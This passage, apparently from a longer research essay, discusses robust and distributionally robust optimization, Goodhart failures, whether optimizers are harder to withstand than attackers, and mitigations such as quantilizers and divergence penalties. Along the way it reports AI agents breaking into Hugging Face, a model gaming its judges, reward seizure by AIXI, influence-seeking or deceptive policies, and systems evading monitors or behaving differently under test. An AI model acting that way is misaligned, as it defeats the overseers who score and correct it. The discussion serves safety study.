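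Herbert Scarf used this idea in 1958 to work out how much stock a newspaper seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. But very different distributions can have the same mean and variance, so the set Scarf considered includes some that ample data would rule out. Many later researchers have instead considered all the distributions within a chosen distance of the recorded data. One common measure, the *Wasserstein distance*, treats each distribution as a pile of sand and finds the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting both how much sand moves and how far.

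Suppose product A earns 3 for each unit of demand, minus a fixed cost of 18, while product B earns 1 per unit and has no fixed cost. Recorded demand averages 10, so A would earn 12 on average and B would earn 10. If the true distribution of demand can lie anywhere within a Wasserstein distance of 2 from the recorded one, average demand could be as low as 8. A would then earn 6 and B would earn 8, so B is the robust choice. The method in effect subtracts a penalty from each decision's expected payoff, and the penalty is larger for decisions whose payoff depends more on the uncertain data. The cautious predictor that Trabucco and colleagues trained was pessimistic in a similar way.

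The planner can adjust the size of the set. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that at a distance of zero, the set contains only the recorded distribution and the problem becomes an ordinary stochastic program. The planner can therefore start with a wide set and shrink it as more data comes in.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes how planning for the worst case counters the optimizer's curse. Distributionally robust decisions "under-promise and over-deliver". The promise is the average outcome under the worst distribution in the set being considered. If that set contains the true distribution, the real average can't be worse than promised.

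The condition becomes harder to meet as the planner considers more options. In Smith and Winkler's example, three projects are all worth zero. If a firm subtracts 2.12 from every estimate, there is a 95% chance that none of the reduced estimates is too high, so the project it picks will probably do at least as well as its reduced estimate. With 1,000 such projects and the same margin, some reduced estimates will almost certainly still be too high, and the firm will pick the highest of them. To keep the 95% protection, it would have to subtract about 3.9.

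The increase is modest because the errors follow a bell curve. If they instead followed the power law used earlier, the margin would have to rise from about 8 for three projects to about 140 for 1,000. A set wide enough for a small comparison can therefore be much too narrow for a large search.

### The charge of excessive caution

Robust optimization ignores how likely each value in the uncertainty set is and judges each choice only by its worst case. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that this can make it too conservative for practical use. If every value within the stated ranges is equally likely, project A earns more than project B two-thirds of the time, yet the robust choice is B. A firm that makes hundreds of such choices, and can survive the bad outcomes, would earn about 25% more by always choosing A than by always choosing B.

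Ben-Tal and Nemirovski reply that some constraints have to hold. In a chemical plant, for example, each stage uses what the previous stages produced, and a plan that requires more material than is available can stop the whole process, however well it performs on average. Where occasional violations are tolerable, they still recommend trying the robust counterpart, because its solution may be almost as good as the non-robust one, as with the truss.

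The truss is good evidence that robustness can require little loss of performance, but it doesn't show that it usually does. The loss was tiny there because many different arms hold the main load almost equally well, so the optimizer could choose among them. The firm, by contrast, has only two projects, and neither is both nearly as good as A on average and as safe as B.

Budgets of uncertainty and ambiguity sets also address this complaint by removing cases the planner considers too unlikely to be worth protecting against. They work well when the errors arise by chance. But a combination of errors that is extremely unlikely in a random load can be nearly certain in a load that somebody has selected, as in the example of the loader's crates.

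Kuhn and colleagues also mention evidence that people dislike unknown probabilities. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on one with an unknown mixture. Many prefer the first, even if the second might offer better odds. This helps explain why planners find robust decisions attractive, but it is weak evidence that those decisions are better.

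### What the set leaves out

The planner normally chooses the uncertainty set before the optimization begins, and the set can contain only possibilities that somebody has thought of. The robust truss withstands small forces on any of its joints, but the calculation did not include rust, and a larger set of forces would not have accounted for it.

A goal omitted from the score is also outside the uncertainty set. If the factory that divides ten units of effort between output and maintenance is scored on sales revenue, and the price could be 20% higher or lower than expected, a robust planner prepares for the lowest price. But at every price in the range, putting all the effort into output earns the most revenue. The robust plan therefore neglects maintenance as completely as the ordinary one, although its guarantee about revenue is still correct.

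A planner who suspects that maintenance matters can include that doubt in the set. Suppose the true value is ln(output) + w × ln(maintenance), where w could be anything from 0 to 1. The robust plan then puts 9 units into output and 1 into maintenance, which guarantees a value of 2.2 whatever w is. If w turns out to be 1, an even split would have achieved 3.2, but the robust plan still avoids the unlimited loss that comes from neglecting maintenance. So robust optimization can deal with uncertainty about the goal. The planner doesn't need to know how much maintenance matters, but she does need to have considered that it might.

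### When the decision changes the uncertainty

Most robust optimization also assumes that the set of possibilities stays the same whatever the planner decides. Suppose a shop has always charged 10 for a product and sold between 80 and 120 a week. The owner wants to choose a new price of up to 20. If she assumes that she will sell at least 80 a week at any price, the robust choice is the highest price, 20, with a guaranteed revenue of 1,600 a week.

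Now suppose that every increase of 1 in the price loses the shop 8 sales a week. At a price of 20, it will sell between 0 and 40 items a week, so its revenue will be at most 800. The owner planned for the worst case, but only among outcomes that were realistic at the old price, and her optimization led her to the price at which that assumption was most wrong.

This is *decision-dependent uncertainty*, as in performative prediction, and it can be handled by letting the uncertainty set vary with the decision. *On Decision-Dependent Uncertainties in Power Systems with High-Share Renewables* (2025) writes the set as U(x), so that each plan x for running the grid has its own range of possible conditions. In the shop, the lowest possible sales at price p are 160 − 8p. The guaranteed revenue is p × (160 − 8p), which reaches its maximum of 800 at the old price of 10.

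*On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) examines how much this helps in larger problems by comparing fixed ambiguity sets with sets that change with the decision. In one problem, a seller chooses prices and stock levels for several products, and raising the price of one product sends customers to similar ones. In the other, a firm chooses where to open facilities, and customers' demand depends on how close the facilities are.

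Taking the response into account reduced average costs on new data by up to 11% in the pricing problem and up to 7% in the location problem. In the pricing problem, it also reduced disappointment, the amount by which real costs exceeded the promised ones, by up to 65%. But computing took 2 to 25 times as long for medium and large pricing problems and 2 to 12 times as long for the location problems.

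In these simulations, Rahimian and Mehrotra generated the new data for the pricing problem with the same formula for customers' responses that they had given the decision-dependent method. The results therefore show the benefit of knowing how people will respond. A seller who had to guess the formula might gain much less. The fixed sets did worst when prices strongly affected average demand, which is also when a wrong formula would probably do the most damage.

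Both methods still performed worse on average than predicted, although distributionally robust optimization is supposed to give cautious predictions. That guarantee applies only when the set contains the true distribution. The sets in these experiments allowed different probabilities for the demand figures in the training data, but excluded figures that had never occurred there.

The planner may also be able to choose to check some of the uncertain numbers before settling on a plan, which would let her be less cautious about them. Researchers have used this approach to study how asking about people's preferences could improve the allocation of donated kidneys in the United States. Such questions can reduce uncertainty about the goal itself, provided that somebody knows what to ask about.

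Deciding what to check can be much harder than making a robust plan. Chen, German and colleagues (2026), in *Robust decision-dependent information discovery is harder than robust optimization*, studied a planner who checks a fixed number of costs, assumes the answers will be as unhelpful as possible, and then picks a plan. With a budget of uncertainty, finding a robust plan without checking is no harder than solving the original problem, but adding checks makes the problem NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. This holds even when the planner only has to pick two items from a list. With 100 items there are just 4,950 possible pairs, but about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 costs to check. Chen and colleagues found a fast method for the case where every cost could rise by the same amount.

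## Whether the absence of an opponent makes the problem harder

Security research and robust optimization both look for guarantees that hold for every case in a stated set. These guarantees don't depend on who picks the case or why, which is the main argument against the claim that optimization without an adversary can be harder to withstand than attack.

### One guarantee for every chooser

Suppose a designer proves that every option in a set S has a true value V of at least 5. If an adversary searches S for the worst option, the designer still gets at least 5. The same goes for an optimizer that takes the option with the highest score U, and for someone who draws an option from a hat. In general,

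min over s in S of V(s) ≤ V(s*),

where s* is the option in S with the highest U. This holds whatever the score is. A design that withstands every attack within S therefore withstands every optimizer confined to S, but a design that withstands the optimizer may still fall to an attack.

The example of the rare scoring flaw shows how much the choosers can differ. Each of 1,000 candidates has a one-in-1,000 chance of triggering a flaw that adds 100 points, so at least one candidate triggers it 63% of the time. The table shows how often each of three choosers picks such a candidate, and how this changes if the flaw lowers the score or doesn't affect it.

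| Effect of the flaw on the score | Random draw | Highest score | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 100 points | 0.1% | 63% | 63% |
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 63% |
| Subtracts 100 points | 0.1% | Practically never | 63% |

An adversary who can submit any candidate will find a flawed one if one exists. An optimizer will too if the flaw raises the score. If the flaw doesn't affect the score, the optimizer finds it no more often than random sampling would, and if the flaw lowers the score, the optimizer avoids it.

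The adversary also does more harm with the flaws that add points. If at least one of the 1,000 candidates has the extra 100 points, the optimizer's pick has an average true value of about 0.28, while the adversary's pick, the worst flawed candidate, averages about −0.28. The difference is small because there are usually only one or two flawed candidates to choose from. With 100,000 candidates, about 100 are flawed, and the averages are about 2.5 for the optimizer and −2.5 for the adversary.

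Comparing an attacker with an optimizer is fair only if both can choose from the same inputs. Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee that covers small changes to a photograph, whether malicious or accidental. It doesn't cover a program that starts from random noise and searches for the picture with the highest "cat" score, because that picture may be far from any photograph. So a network can be secure against the stated attack and still fail under optimization. But an attacker who could submit any picture would defeat it too, so the failure shows that the threat model was too narrow, not that optimizers are harder to withstand than attackers.

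The guarantee must also concern the true value. The robust factory plan came with a correct guarantee about revenue, and it neglected maintenance completely.

A guarantee that covers everything can also reduce performance more than is necessary when there is no opponent. The most robust CIFAR-10 network, for example, makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary one. A designer who faces only an optimizer could do without protection against flaws that never raise the score, if she knew which they were.

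### Why a clean test record may not help

Designers seldom have such a guarantee for anything as complicated as a learned evaluator, so they rely on evidence from the cases they have tried. Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) explains why such evidence can fail under any strong selection, hostile or not.

The post opens with the number 82,000, which can be written using only the digits 0 and 1 in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. Nobody knows whether any number above 1 also works in base 6. A mathematician would call the question open, but a scientist would conclude that there is no such number, because the coincidence becomes exponentially less likely as numbers get longer and people have checked every number up to 2,000 digits. Garrabrant thinks we should act on the scientist's answer. If he had to choose between a 1% chance of the world being destroyed and its certain destruction if such a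 number exists, he would choose the second.

He thinks this attitude fails for AI because optimization turns small probabilities into large ones. A random draw from a standard bell curve exceeds 4 only about once in 32,000 times, but the highest of a million draws almost always does, falling short less than once in 50 trillion times.

His other example shows that a small mistake in the target matters more as the search gets stronger. A search draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the winner comes from the top of the range about 51% of the time. If the target is 0.501 instead, the figure is 49%, and a designer who had typed the wrong target would need thousands of trials to notice. With 1,000 numbers, the figures are 93% and 7%. With a million, the winner is practically always close to 1 under the first target and close to 0 under the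 second.

Ordinary testing has the same weakness. Suppose a designer checks 10,000 random options and finds no flaw. She can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 10,000 are flawed, which is reassuring if people will use options at random. But a search over a million options could then include as many as 300 flawed ones, and if the flaw adds enough to the score, the search will select one of them. To be 95% confident that such a search has at most a 5% chance of including a flawed option, she would need about 58 million random checks with no flaw found.

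A commenter on the post thought that the puzzle supports the opposite conclusion. If no number works in base 6, building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) won't create one, and betting humanity's future on there being no such number looks better than the other bets people might make on AI. This seems right about the puzzle, because selection makes rare options likely but can't produce options that don't exist. But designers hardly ever have evidence about their systems as good as the evidence about base 6. Garrabrant wants the kind of understanding of AI systems that engineers have of steam engines and rockets. He doesn't ask for certainty that a system is safe, which he calls an impossibly high standard.

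Nate Soares (2017), then MIRI's director, makes the comparison with security more explicit in his talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. He imagines a program with a dozen vulnerabilities, none of which causes real trouble in ordinary use. An intelligent attacker may find all twelve and chain them together. If each one came up by chance in one session out of 100, independently of the others, all twelve would coincide about once in 10²⁴ sessions, so normal use would give no warning. Soares says he worries that an AI system searches a very large space, and that the highest value of an objective often lies at an extreme, where designers haven't looked. He says his worry is not that the system might act as an adversary.

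The attacker in this story can work towards a break-in through eleven steps that gain him nothing, which many optimizers cannot do. A training process that keeps whatever scores better selects for the first step only if that step raises the score by itself. A system that plans ahead does not have this limitation, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face combined several steps within single runs. Soares's comparison therefore fits planners much better than it fits simple search.

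Yudkowsky finds the similarity in the assumptions a design depends on. His dialogue for MIRI cites companies that sent email with a reply address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, and assumed that replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and received the replies, along with undeliverable messages that contained bank statements. The companies could have protected themselves by thinking hard about what might arrive at that address, if they were clever enough, but choosing an address they controlled would have made that cleverness unnecessary.

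### What the owner of an optimizer knows

Some people argue that optimization might still be harder to deal with than attack, partly because no threat model limits the search. A defender can list a burglar's goals and tools, but nobody can list what an optimizer may find.

This is only partly true, because the owner of an optimizer often knows much more about it than a bank knows about its thieves. She wrote the score, so she knows what the search selects for, and she decides how many candidates it compares. If she keeps the best of 1,000 random candidates, selection can't raise the chance of getting any particular kind of candidate by more than a factor of 1,000. Yudkowsky's program, with one bad input in 10²³⁰⁰, would be safe from a search like that, though not from an attacker who studied its code.

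The owner lacks a description of the damage. A bank knows that an empty vault is a loss, but with a flawed score, the losses are the options that combine a high U with a low V, and nobody has a list of them. She may also be wrong about the optimizer. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them ended up sharing a message board. The factor of 1,000 applies only to picking from random candidates, and gradient ascent and planning can reach options that random sampling would never produce.

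Another reason is that the error lies in the goal, so no agreed test reveals the failure. Everybody can see when KataGo loses a game of Go, but a search that exploits an error in the score raises the score, just as a successful search would.

The owner of a search has an advantage when there is no opponent. She doesn't need 58 million random checks to protect the search if she can check the single option it returns. For example, an engineer with a wind tunnel can test the winning wing before anyone flies in it. If the wing is bad, she has lost some time but learned something about the evaluator. A defender usually can't test an attacker's plan before the attacker carries it out.

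Checking the winning option works less well if it is a policy that will act in thousands of different situations. Checking also fails if the option affects the people or models who check it. The writing model that Liu and colleagues trained learned a trick that fooled its small judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1. And sometimes there is nothing to check against. *Against Proxy*, a philosophical paper about when maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes, notes that proxies can be useful when true values are too complicated to measure. So the cases where people most need a proxy also tend to be the ones where they can't check the result.

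Attacks can also be hard to notice, because skilled intruders try to hide. But once somebody finds an intruder, hardly anyone disputes that something went wrong. With a recommender system, people can study it for years and still disagree about whether it has been good for its users.

### Letting the optimizer in

A bank can refuse to deal with a stranger, but the owner of an optimizer wants its discoveries, including the surprising ones. Both a real success and an exploit can appear as a high score on an unfamiliar design. On the protein-binding task in Design-Bench, plain gradient ascent found a design with more than twice the true score of the best one in the data. An owner who rejected everything unlike past designs might have discarded it.

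Search engines have this problem too, because they have to accept pages from anyone, including people trying to game their rankings. According to the 2019 post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Google began as an expert in computer networks and became an expert in security, because for a while most of its changes to Search were meant to make gaming harder. Shops, courts and tax offices can't shut everyone out either. An optimizer's owner is in a better position than any of them if she can read a proposal before acting on it.

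Reading only some proposals may just move the problem to the unread ones. The same post describes a prison that puts inmates to work around the building. If the staff watch office block 17 and punish anyone they catch digging there, the inmates may well do good work in block 17 and dig an escape tunnel in block 18. The prison gets more useful work but is no more secure. The inmates are adversaries, but training can have a similar effect without any plotting, which is why METR worried about penalizing only the cheating that a monitor detects.

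The owner can also run the search again. If a system does something harmful in 1% of runs, 300 test runs have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. She can also repeat the search with a second evaluator, trained on different data, and see whether the winner still scores well. She can't rerun a burglar's attack in this way. Her advantage lasts only as long as the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which a system that recognizes tests might not do.

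### Pressure and deterrence

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the harm from an imperfect score depends on how much optimization is applied to it, and they consider the problem especially important in AI for that reason. When a company makes its AI system better at finding high scores, it increases the optimization applied to every score it uses. Attackers get more capable too, but not because the company improved its own product.

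But the owner controls this pressure. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim calls regressional and extremal failures "over-optimization mistakes" that should be avoidable, because people already know what to be concerned about. He argues that the risks would be technically solvable if people could be persuaded not to do the things that cause them. Someone under attack has no such control over how hard the attacker tries. An owner who optimizes less gives up some gains, though, and may not know when to stop, because the score can keep rising after the true value has started to fall, as it did in Gao's experiments.

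Greater capability adds strain, but it can also strengthen the evaluator. In those experiments, larger reward models withstood optimization better, so an owner who improves her evaluator along with her optimizer may keep up. Whether the two improve together in practice is an empirical question.

Someone running an optimizer can stop the search and repair the score. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said in a debate quoted in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* that one would have to be "rather incompetent" not to build in a way to add terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. The post objects that this assumes nobody will exploit the gap before the repair. LeCun is plainly right about a vacuum cleaner that drives backwards, but if a government's computers are insecure, a powerful intruder is already inside by the time anybody notices. Being able to stop an optimizer also helps only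 if the people running it recognize that they should. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests after an early alert, but saw no need to.

The last of the usual reasons is that the threat of punishment doesn't deter an optimizer. Most people who could commit fraud don't, partly because they might go to prison, so a company can survive with many flaws that nobody exploits. A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* who had worked at a consulting firm described fraud prevention as fairly dysfunctional even at big, successful companies. He doubted this was a strategic mistake, because fraud costs such companies a tiny fraction of their yearly budget. A hundredfold increase would ruin them, but they have no reason to expect one.

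That calculation depends on the number and skill of fraudsters staying roughly the same from year to year. With automated search, both can change overnight if somebody installs a better model or runs a thousand copies of it. Deterrence does, however, work well on many optimizers that mean no harm, such as firms that can be fined for gaming a safety standard or students who can lose their places for gaming an exam.

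Penalties in training do something similar for AI systems. Suppose a cheat earns 1 extra point, monitors catch it 10% of the time, and the penalty is 20 points. The cheat loses 1 point on average, so training discourages it. If monitors catch a second cheat only 1% of the time, it gains 0.8 points on average, and training encourages it. A human fraudster who knew these figures would make the same calculation, but he would have to guess them or risk prison to find out. During training, a system can try both cheats thousands of times, and getting caught only lowers its score.

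### Christiano's two concerns

An owner has all these advantages when her optimizer is not working against her. An exchange on Arbital was about whether she can count on that. In it, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, separated the concern that someone who optimizes for X will get it and regret it from the concern that they will get a system that pursues something else, Y.

Christiano didn't dismiss either concern. He found it "intuitive and pretty defensible" to assume, as a precaution, that a maximizer might maximize very well. He thought it much more speculative to assume that any impressive result of training might be a malicious superintelligence. He complained that the article argued for the first assumption but relied on the second.

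Yudkowsky answered that both concerns call for some of a cryptographer's habits. With the first, a designer who forbids one bad solution tends to get the nearest one she forgot to forbid, so she has to search the options as thoroughly as the system will. With the second, the system may pretend to pursue X while pursuing Y. He thought systems would pursue Y by default, and offered human beings as evidence. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people have no explicit drive to do so and need a technical education even to understand what evolution was selecting for.

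*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) calls what a system is optimized to do its purpose, and what it optimizes for, if anything, its goal. The vacuum cleaner's purpose is to register few bumps, but it need not have a goal. A system can have a hidden Y only if it has a goal.

The two concerns are harder to keep apart than Christiano's wording suggests, because a system that pursues exactly X can also become an opponent. Arbital's example is AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for a general AI that chooses whatever actions will maximize a reward signal. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it to train the machine. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the machine could get more reward by seizing the signal from them. AIXI would still be maximizing exactly what it was designed to maximize, but its creators' control would stand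 in its way, which makes AIXI their adversary by the definition used here.

Christiano later described how training might produce the second kind of system. As *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes him, training tries enormous numbers of policies and keeps those that perform well. Some policies might seek influence for its own sake, and these would also perform well, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence. He wrote that he didn't know how often this would happen.

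The answer depends on whether influence-seeking policies score better than honest ones. If they score exactly as well and make up one in 1,000 of the top scorers, training will pick one of them about one time in 1,000. This matches the row in the table of three choosers where the flaw has no effect on the score. If they score even slightly better, a strong search will favour them heavily. This could happen wherever the tests have flaws that an honest policy would not exploit. It isn't far-fetched, since OpenAI found that it had rewarded agents for breaking into things when they lacked a tool. However, rewarding break-ins is not the same as producing a system that seeks influence.

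### Whether training thinks back

Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with security. In the discussion of his post *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he argued that security engineers need their special habits because an intelligent opponent is looking for flaws in their work, whereas the mathematical principles that govern training are not "thinking back" at anybody. Pope agrees that a misaligned AI, once built, would be thinking back. But he sees the research problem as building an AI that doesn't game its specification, and he sees no opponent in that problem.

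Pope also doubts the argument from evolution. He doesn't think the comparison makes much sense, because evolution worked on people indirectly, through genes that shaped how their brains learned, while researchers train the whole system directly. He also doesn't expect a model trained to predict people's preferences to make people more predictable, because the model predicts without having prediction as a goal, much as people see without making it a long-term goal to see well.

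One of Pope's critics accepted that training is neutral, a search over possible programs for one that does well on the data and score that developers supply. But the program it finds may itself reason, and whether it reasons against its developers depends on what they supplied. On this view, developers have to take care before training, because most choices of data and score will not produce the system they want. Pope thinks that system is much easier to get, since large models first learn from huge amounts of text and so acquire sensible ways of generalizing from a limited signal. The two sides mostly agree about the nature of training but disagree about how many of the available choices lead to a system that works against its developers.

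Pope is right that training doesn't think, but a search can find a flaw that raises the score without thinking. Picking the highest of 1,000 numbers takes no thought, and it hit the flaw as often as the adversary did. He does show that training has no tendency toward flaws that don't raise the score, whereas an adversary would look for those too.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gives a different reason for optimism. In his comments on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, he predicts that a system with a simple explicit goal would be useless long before it reached human intelligence, because it would keep ignoring common sense. He expects that developers will have to build systems that understand common-sense rules, and that these systems won't relentlessly pursue one simple objective. They may be uncertain about the goal, which would give them reason to avoid extreme states of the world,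 since those tend to be good for only a few possible goals. They may also pick up people's aversion to risk, and some facts that should constrain them, such as that people don't want to die, are very easy to learn.

The factory example supports the point about uncertainty. A manager who is sure that only output matters puts no effort into maintenance. Another manager might think maintenance could matter anywhere from not at all to as much as output, with every weight in that range equally likely. If he aims for the best average result, he will put a third of his effort into maintenance. He doesn't need to know the right weight, but he does need to recognize that maintenance might matter.

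The evidence from AI agents supports Shah's argument less well. METR's tests of o3 showed that a model can understand what people want and still not act on it. A few of the agents in July showed restraint, but Shah's argument holds only if restraint is normal.

Shah doesn't dismiss security, but he would rather avoid strong adversarial optimization than withstand it. He thinks avoiding it requires very low failure rates, because a random failure could turn into an adversary that is hard to correct. But as long as no such failure has happened, nothing is working against the developers' detectors. He adds that this assumes gradual progress, and that he would be much less optimistic if he expected AI systems to become vastly more capable in a single jump.

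### The rejoinder that learning tests assumptions

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, a post from about 2024, tries to explain why a neutral process would put pressure on a design at all. Its author finds the standard argument intuitively reasonable but understands why many people aren't persuaded by talk of strange selection forces, and so looks for a more specific argument in cases with no enemy.

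In one example, the biologist Michael Wade bred populations of insects and repeatedly selected those with the fewest adults. The selected populations stayed small in different ways. Fertility fell in some, as one might expect, but in others the insects took longer to develop, and in others the adults ate more of the eggs and larvae. In another example, the organizer of a role-playing game has planned epic battles, but the players work out that under his rules, bread, garlic and a cheap healing potion make a bomb that kills every enemy.

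According to the post, these cases resemble a break-in because each involves a learner that somebody has assumed won't learn a particular thing. In the post's argument, developers train an AI system on the assumption that it can't learn some undesirable behaviour from what they give it, but they also want it to learn better than they do. If the assumption is false, a good enough learner may discover the behaviour. The developers would then be better off with a worse learner, so their wish for a capable system conflicts with their safety even though nobody intends any harm.

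The post applies this to an AI programmer whose developers reward good code and penalize security holes. One day it writes a program with a hole they can't see, and they give it full marks, which rewards it for writing holes they can't see.

A commenter objected that a false assumption can cause harm whether or not the system can discover the error. A nuclear reactor designed around a false assumption can fail without understanding anything, and an intelligent system might notice that an assumption will soon stop holding and do nothing about it. The author replied that the assumptions at issue are about the learner itself, such as the assumption that a model trained only to predict text won't learn to plan far ahead.

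The rejoinder answers Pope's point well, because it holds even if training doesn't think or have a motive. It is weaker as an argument that the situation is adversarial. The owner of a bridge with a rotten beam would prefer lighter lorries, but that doesn't make the lorries her opponents. The rejoinder also leaves open how often the assumptions are false. And the same ability that helps a better learner find where an assumption fails can also help it learn what its developers want it to learn, including what they meant by their instructions. Which of the two affects the system's behaviour depends on what training rewards.

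### Which kind of harder

An adversary that chooses from the same options as an optimizer can do anything the optimizer does, and some things the optimizer never would, so withstanding optimization is not a logically stronger requirement than withstanding attack. The usual reasons for calling optimization harder don't change this, because none gives the optimizer an option that an equally equipped adversary would lack.

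The other reading, that the requirement can be harder to specify and check, holds for some systems but not others. A glider wing chosen by gradient ascent is not a harder problem than sabotage, because its owner can stop the search and test the wing. An AI system that writes long research reports and is trained on whether reviewers approve of them is different. Its training optimizes strongly for a score whose errors nobody knows, and checking a report properly may take as long as writing it. A saboteur could submit the same misleading report and would be at least as dangerous. But reviewers who expected sabotage would know what to look for, while those who only see approval rising may have no reason to check for problems.

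Some of the most alarming arguments in this dispute don't bear on either reading, because they describe opponents. A policy that seeks influence and a system that pretends to pursue X both have better access to a company's systems than most outside attackers get. If training produces them, the company faces an attack from inside and loses the advantages it expected from owning the optimizer.

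## Limiting the search, hardening the measure or removing the conflict

The owner of an optimizer usually can't list the options that would hurt her, but she can limit how hard it searches, make its score harder to game, or design the system so that no part of it gains from gaming the score. Each approach has drawbacks, and they differ in how well they work when the system also has an opponent.

### Picking at random from the top

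In a paper for a 2016 workshop, MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, a system designed not to aim for the highest-scoring action. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the designers start from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people might take in the same position, weighted by likelihood. The quantilizer then ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

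Write γ(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the distribution and scales it up to a total of 1, so Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. If every action has a cost c(a) that can't be negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions causes at most 1/q times the expected harm of that distribution. If people would cause a certain disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of their actions will cause it at most one time in 10,000.

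The score decides which actions the quantilizer keeps, but it doesn't appear in the bound. An adversary could rewrite the score to rank every disaster at the top, or choose the costs after studying the design, and the bound would still hold. To get around the bound, the adversary would have to change the trusted distribution, perhaps by planting disasters in the records of human behaviour that the designers built it from. If this raised the share of disasters from one in a million to one in 100, the bound would allow a disaster every time.

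According to MIRI, quantilizing is also the best strategy among those that limit costs in this way. A guarantee for every possible cost must cover a cost that falls on a single action, so no action may have a probability above γ(a)/q. The highest expected score then comes from giving the best action its full allowance, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. Taking the best of 100 random actions obeys the same limit but scores lower on average. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the best of 100 averages 2.51, while a 1% quantilizer averages 2.67.

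How much true value this gives up depends on the errors in the score. When true values and errors both followed bell curves, the highest-scoring of a million candidates had a true value of about 3.4, while a 1% quantilizer would average about 1.9. With the rare flaw that adds 100 points to one candidate in 1,000, the quantilizer averages about 2.4, compared with 1.4 for the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, because only a tenth of the candidates in the top 1% have the flaw.

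*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some places. Suppose 100 rooms in a building deserve a high reward, and a faulty sensor reports an even higher reward in a worthless room. A maximizer settles in the worthless room. The quantilizing agent visits every room, then picks at random among those whose reported reward exceeds a threshold, so its chance of picking the worthless one is 1 in 101. Some other kinds of randomness don't help. For example, an agent that goes to the highest reading 90% of the time and to a random room otherwise would still spend at least 90% of its time in the worthless room.

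MIRI warns that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a dangerous plan has six steps, and people take each dangerous step one time in ten, so they complete the plan one time in a million. If the dangerous step always scores highest, a 10% quantilizer that chooses each step separately will always complete the plan. A 10% quantilizer that chooses between complete plans will carry it out at most one time in 100,000, but its plans have to cover everything that might happen along the way.

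The bound also applies to successes. If one human attempt in a billion would cure a disease, a 1% quantilizer will find the cure at most once in ten million attempts. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people sometimes do well, but are poorly suited to making discoveries that people would almost never make.

### Penalties for moving away

Developers of language models more often limit the search with a KL penalty. Training then maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope this will keep the model close to the kind of text that the evaluator scores reliably.

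KL divergence is an average, though, so it can stay low while a few rare answers become vastly more common. Kwa and colleagues proved that if a score has heavy-tailed errors, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while their true value is no better than the original model's. For example, the power-law error from earlier exceeds x with probability 1/x². A model could leave 999 answers in 1,000 as they were and replace the last with one whose error is above 10,000. Such errors average 20,000, so the average score rises by about 20, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.01. If the error followed a standard bell curve, the same divergence could raise its average by no more than 0.14.

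The penalty works when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues showed that relaxing it then raises the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit. They also checked whether the trick with rare answers would work against Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best input their directed search found scored 2.24, while the language model's usual answers averaged 0.33. Producing that input 1% of the time would raise the average by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13, so the trick fails against this model, at least with the inputs they found.

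Even with heavy tails, training may not find the bad policies. Kwa and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on how training proceeds, but they think a bad result is likely if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, as many do. Developers could avoid the problem by clipping the scores to a fixed range. Researchers do this with Atari games, where they count any change in the score as at most one point. Clipping would be a bad way to train a stock-trading system, because a large loss and a ruinous one would receive the same score.

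In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan recommend penalizing the *chi-squared divergence* instead of the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence is the average ratio of an outcome's new probability to its old one, minus 1, while the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. If an answer becomes a million times as likely, the ratio is a million, but the logarithm of the ratio is only about 14.

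The 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 99, which makes the limits comparable. The table shows how likely a one-in-a-million disaster could become under each limit.

| Limit | Highest possible chance of the disaster |
|---|---|
| 1% quantilizer | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | About 1% |
| KL divergence of 4.6 | About 38% |

An adversary who controlled the score could push the system towards these worst cases, but an ordinary optimizer would reach them only if they happened to score extremely well.

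The chi-squared penalty comes with a guarantee about the true value. Suppose the proxy and the true goal have a correlation of r under the base policy, which might be typical human behaviour. Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations. *Correlated Proxies* proves that

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × (gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

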